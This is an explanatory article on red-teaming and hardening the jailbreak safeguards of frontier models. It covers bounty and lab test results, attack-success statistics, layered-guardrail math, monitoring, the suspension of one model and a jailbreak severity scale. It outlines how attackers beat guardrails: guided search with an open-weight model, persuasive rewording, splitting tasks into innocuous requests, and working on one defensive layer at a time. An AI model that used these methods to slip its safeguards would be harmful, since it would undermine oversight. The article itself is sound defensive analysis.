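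The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5.4% of the short tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 56.6% and Opus 4.7 to complete 73%, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Both Opus models had their usual safeguards in place. Anthropic says that most of the tasks were simple and that it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. Simple tasks are often the hardest to tell apart from legitimate work, so the 5.4% may overstate the danger. But the attacker was an older and weaker model than its target, and a human expert might do better.

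The tenfold difference also calls for some caution. Flagged requests usually fall back to Opus 4.8, and the same attacker got that model to complete more than half of the tasks. The new safeguards therefore mainly withhold Fable 5's extra ability over Opus 4.8, and they do much less to stop an attacker who is satisfied with the weaker model.

The system may need some time to recognise what a user is doing, even when the user isn't trying to evade it. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in a browser into working attacks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

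People outside Anthropic also tested the safeguards, although many of them attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar protection instead of Fable 5 itself:

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
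| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About five days on each of two approaches | Exploited a flaw in Firefox; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreak techniques | No harmful answers to single requests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, then some longer tasks in part |

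When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it cited a bounty program with more than 1,000 hours of attacks as evidence for the model's safeguards. Participants spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8, which had the same classifier but a different probe. They had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, which Anthropic's own automated attacker could do.

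The private bounty did test Fable 5, but it was small. If every submission had the same independent chance of success, zero successes in 2,000 submissions would still be compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.15%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

The last two rows of the table compare fixed and adaptive attacks. The unnamed partner and the UK institute both had the final launch version of the safeguards. None of the 30 public techniques worked, but the institute's red-teamers took a few hours to develop a new one that obtained answers about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses tools. It sometimes got the model through several malicious steps, but they could not yet reliably get the model to complete a whole task.

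These interim results came from a short test. The institute warned that it had spent much of the time adapting its methods to a new setting, so the hours are not comparable with those for other systems. The results still suggest that the safeguards fell short of Anthropic's expectation for single questions, though not for complete attacks. During the dispute that followed the launch, researchers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but the company gave no figures from that test.

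### Fable 5.1 and an independent comparison

For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic revised the automated test. It removed two tasks, added seven, isolated the test system more strictly and ran the test eight times on each model. It retested Fable 5 under the new conditions and found the two models comparably robust. Because the tasks changed, these results can't be compared with the earlier 5.4%.

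Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its red-teamers found no universal jailbreak, and Fable 5.1 alone never produced a complete working exploit. They reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic judged to be permitted work. In the other ten, the red-teamers had divided the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of these ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps.

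Glukhov and colleagues had described this weakness in theory. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without the pieces Fable 5.1 supplied. If so, the guardrail's failure made little difference. The system card doesn't report a test of this, which would have been the most useful comparison.

Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, used its own automated attacker to try to get answers to 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful answers to only two, both dual-use. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1. It rates severity by four criteria: how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task the method works on, how little effort it takes to turn the method into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A critical jailbreak scores high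 on all four, so the statement does not rule out many less severe ones.

Franco's comparison is less favourable to the new model. It started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, far beyond cybersecurity, and an uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks. In the guided search, that model generated several versions of a request, used the responses to pick the best and developed those further. The persuasive rewording was a single attempt without feedback. The fixed disguises included standard encodings and familiar role-play formats. The results were as follows:

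| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Share of search and persuasion prompts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Guided search, counting only prompts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasive rewording, counting only prompts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

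The fixed disguises almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Guided search succeeded much more often, usually within the first one or two rounds. These attacks needed only a model that anyone can download, with no human expert.

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under guided search nearly disappears in the rows that count only prompts with a reply. Franco infers that the advantage came mostly from Fable 5 declining to engage more often, and that it was not much harder to break once it answered. Some of the empty replies may have been classifier blocks, since the API blocks flagged requests by default. A block is a success for a provider, so the first row better measures how the product performs. The later rows also compare the models on different prompts, because each model answered a different set.

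Fable 5.1's weakness to persuasion is the most striking result, but its size is uncertain. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 several months after the other two models, using a newer attacking model that may have been more persuasive, and has not retested Fable 5 with it. A better attacker can't explain every change, though, because the success rate of guided search on child safety fell from 10.17% to 5.49%. Anthropic's own tests also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more willing than its predecessor to go along with certain academic and historical framings.

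Franco's figures are compatible with Anthropic's finding that the two Fable models are comparably robust, because Anthropic tested cybersecurity. In that category, Franco's success rate for guided search and persuasion together was 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's rate was 45.6% on psychological manipulation, which the Fable models' special classifiers do not target, so more depends on the model's own refusals. The UK institute had found the same unevenness between subjects in 2025.

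### When layers fail together

Providers combine guardrails in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how often they miss the same attacks. With two layers, the share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. With two miss rates of 10%, the share is 1% when the errors are independent (ρ = 0), 3.7% when ρ is 0.3, and 10% when ρ is 1. In the last case, the second layer adds nothing. If the layers tend to make opposite mistakes, ρ is negative and the share falls below 1%.

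The layers' errors can be correlated even when the layers have nothing in common, because attacks differ in quality. Suppose that 90% of attacks are crude and each layer misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are skilled and each layer misses 91%. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall. If the errors are independent within each group, the two layers together still miss 8.3% of all attacks, nearly all of them skilled. A third layer of the same kind would reduce this only to 7.5%, compared with the 0.1% expected from multiplying the three overall miss rates.

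An adaptive attacker can also work on one layer at a time. Suppose each attempt has a one in ten chance of passing each of two independent layers. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded needs 100 attempts on average. If the system reveals which layer blocked the attempt, and the attacker can keep whatever got past the first layer while working on the second, the average falls to 20, because the ten attempts needed for each layer are added instead of multiplied.

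The evidence from real systems on whether combining guardrails helps is mixed. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked when they combined several detectors. This is not surprising, since most of the detectors they tested were small language models of the same type, trained on similar mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks. The two guardrails on GPT-5 differed more, and the monitor caught all but one of the UK institute's jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals. Providers therefore gain more from adding a different kind of guardrail than from adding another of the same kind.

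Testing each layer separately doesn't show how often the layers miss the same attacks. To measure this, a tester has to record what every layer would have done with each attack, including attacks that an earlier layer stopped. The attacks also have to target the whole system, because attacks aimed at one layer don't show how the others would perform against someone trying to get past all of them.

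## Repair and monitoring after release

Some attacks get past every layer, and testing before a release will not find them all. After release, a provider that hosts its model can still pay people to report jailbreaks, retrain a classifier, search its logs, suspend accounts and give wider access to people it has vetted. Anthropic's plans for Claude Fable 5 depended on this kind of work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company expected people to find jailbreaks, probably including universal ones in time. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to find, and to detect and shut down the attacks that succeeded.

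### Bounties and their terms

A provider can learn about a jailbreak most easily from the person who found it. Anthropic runs a standing bounty programme through HackerOne, which gives accepted participants free access to its most advanced model with the current classifiers and lets them submit reports at any time. Unlike a contest before launch, which tests one version for a few weeks, a standing programme continues testing as the model and its classifiers change.

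*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that the terms of bounty programmes limit what they achieve. Participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher whose technique also works on another company's model may therefore be unable to warn that company. The provider grades each report by criteria the researcher can't see, and it has a reason to grade low because companies like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing.

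Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. Both writers have first-hand experience of the system and would like it to give testers more power.

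Some secrecy is necessary, because anyone can use a jailbreak that becomes public before the provider has fixed it. In software security, researchers observe a temporary embargo, staying silent for a few months while the company repairs the flaw and then publishing. Since 1988, the coordination centre CERT/CC has taken in reports of these flaws and passed them to every affected company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would also grade them. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models to CERT/CC, though it depends on the companies choosing to respond.

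### Retraining on a new technique

Once a provider has a working example of a jailbreak, it can generate variations and train the classifier on them. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after training on a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report in June 2026 supports their view. The company had a new classifier ready within three weeks and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

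A fix like this protects every user of a hosted model at once, but only from then on. It tends to be narrow, as Howe and colleagues found when they varied an attack only slightly. The new training can also cause false alarms on harmless requests that resemble the attack.

Retraining works better when combined with monitoring. If a technique still gets through 1% of the time after retraining, an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average to succeed, and the provider will have a record of about 99 failures.

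### Monitoring accounts and logs

A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately does not take into account a user's earlier attempts to get around it. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated search can defeat even strong classifiers but triggers a great many blocks in the process, which would probably get an ordinary account banned.

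Counting each user's blocked messages gives much stronger evidence of an attack than a single block does. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless messages. A user who sends 1,000 harmless messages can expect one block. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more blocks is about one in nine million. An attacker who is blocked nine times out of ten reaches ten blocks after about 11 attempts.

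The errors are correlated in practice, because people ask about the same subjects repeatedly. If the classifier wrongly blocks 5% of a biologist's messages, the biologist will have about 50 blocks after 1,000 messages. A provider that suspended everyone with ten blocks would lose many of its biologists. The provider has to consider what the user asked for in the blocked messages and whether they look like variations on one forbidden request. This usually requires a slower review by a larger model or a person. An attacker can also open several accounts, and the provider needs other information, such as payment details or network addresses, to link them.

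A provider can search its logs for attacks that no classifier flagged. After retraining a classifier to catch a new technique, it can run the new version over stored conversations to see whether anyone used the technique before the fix. The provider can't take back answers an attacker has already read, but serious misuse usually takes many answers, and the provider can withhold the rest.

Retaining traffic for monitoring reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days and will do the same for future models that are at least as capable, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. The company says it uses this data to counter misuse, not to train new models. But TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reported that the policy overrode earlier contracts in which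 Anthropic had agreed to keep no data. Microsoft restricted access to Fable 5 because of the policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". The 30-day limit also weakens security, because an attacker who works slowly enough can continue after the early records have been deleted.

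### Wider access for verified professionals

For high-risk security work, the provider has to know who the user is. More monitoring does not settle whether a penetration test is authorised, because a user can lie about it.

Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5, is an example of such access. Anthropic released it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Vetting gives the provider information that no classifier can get from a message, and it lets a hospital's security team do work that the provider would block for an anonymous user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that AI currently gives defenders an advantage that may be temporary, so delay in giving them the best models wastes part of it.

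Applicants for this access must complete paperwork, wait for approval and give up some anonymity. Independent researchers and small companies may find it harder to prove their credentials than a large bank does. Vetted accounts are also more valuable to thieves, and vetted employees can misuse them, so the provider still has to monitor these accounts even though it blocks fewer of their requests.

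### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 expecting to adjust its guardrails afterwards. The company told Fortune (2026) that the model might block some benign requests at first and that it was already working on improvements. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the US government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

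Almost immediately, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on sensitive subjects, including explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources. The company added that getting the model to continue after a refusal does not switch off the separate classifiers. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content, though outsiders cannot check that review.

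The report that led to the suspension came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's major investors. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to share a method of getting past the safeguards, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat without further details.

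The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic complied by cutting off all users by about 10 p.m.

#### The reasons for the order

Anthropic said the order cited national security authorities but did not describe the specific concern. One official told Axios that the government did not consider other companies' models a national security threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set. The official said any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could make sure its own security was strong enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused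 access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has used this power fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never before applied it to every foreign national.

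#### What the Amazon researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read the report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the work as ordinary repair. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris does not consider this a jailbreak, because defenders find, fix and test flaws every day.

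Anthropic's account became less dismissive over time. On 12 June, the company described a demonstration that had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it acknowledged that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But it maintained that the technique had given access to nothing unique to Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest.

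If those tests are right, the report gave attackers almost nothing new. But the tests do not show what else the technique could have made the model do. Known and planted flaws are a poor test of whether Fable 5 would also have found vulnerabilities that weaker models miss, which was the ability that worried the government. Anthropic based its assessment on what the researchers had obtained, while officials seem to have considered what the model might do if its guardrails failed.

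#### Critics of both sides

More than a hundred security experts called for the government to withdraw the order, Techzine reported. Moussouris argued that the order took a useful tool from defenders without hindering attackers, since foreign and open-weight models outside US control would catch up within months. Anthropic had itself chosen Moussouris to review the report, but Moussouris told The Atlantic that the company was not paying for the opinion (quoted in Willison, 2026).

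Other critics thought the policy contradicted itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called the order "simply cartoonish" coming from a government that favoured selling advanced AI chips to China. Ball could not tell whether the motive was extreme caution about national security or hostility to Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to drive Chinese-born researchers out of American companies.

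Anthropic's critics blamed its marketing. The company had called the first Mythos model too dangerous for general release, then promoted Fable 5 by stressing the safeguards that restricted the same abilities. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if you "describe your product as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe you. The criticism is partly fair because Anthropic's warnings made it harder to argue that a partial bypass was unimportant. But it does not explain why the government needed to act within a day and without publishing its reasons.

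#### The return on 1 July

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out in a letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

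Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their guardrails, so they could test both before release. It offered staff and computing power for joint research and said it would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks.

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour in the report, and that trying would only make the model less useful for defence. The first prediction seems too strong, at least for the exact technique, which Anthropic says now almost always fails against the new classifier. The second was more accurate, since the classifier caused extra false alarms in ordinary programming.

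An independent test after the return was more favourable to the guardrails. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (29 July 2026) reports that testers broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was. Software security uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem that can never be fully solved needs such a scale, so that organisations can decide what to fix first.

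In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
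| Breadth | How many offensive tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

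Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models, so a jailbreak could be simple to use and still produce only beginner's work. Capability gain is also lower if the model produces many results and only some are correct, because the attacker then needs the expertise to tell which ones are.

The total of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level, which can be none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if the provider has no quick fix or if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software. If they couldn't, a disastrous discovery could look minor because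 the technique worked only once.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a common piece of logging software. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw at that time, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak would have received a serious rating. A jailbreak that produced the same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell.

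Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can get elsewhere makes sense for a provider deciding what to repair first, since blocking an answer that is available elsewhere achieves little. It is less suitable for tracking how dangerous AI has become. If every company's models gained the same offensive skill with equally weak guardrails, a jailbreak of any one of them would add little to what the others offered, and its rating would fall as the total danger rose. A jailbreak's score can also change even if the model stays the same, because publishing a secret technique raises its discoverability and a rival's new release can lower the jailbreak's capability gain.

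By Anthropic's account, the finding in the Amazon report would have a capability gain of zero or close to it, and a gain of zero would rate CJS-0. The scale alone would not have ended the dispute, because the two sides would still have had to agree on which tools to compare the model with and who should run the comparison. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale but want independent experts to be able to review a company's grades, and want developers to extend the scale beyond cybersecurity to other catastrophic risks.

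Anthropic was already applying the four criteria to Fable 5.1 in September, and the effort then spread beyond the original partners. On 10 November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rating system's criteria, which include capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft.
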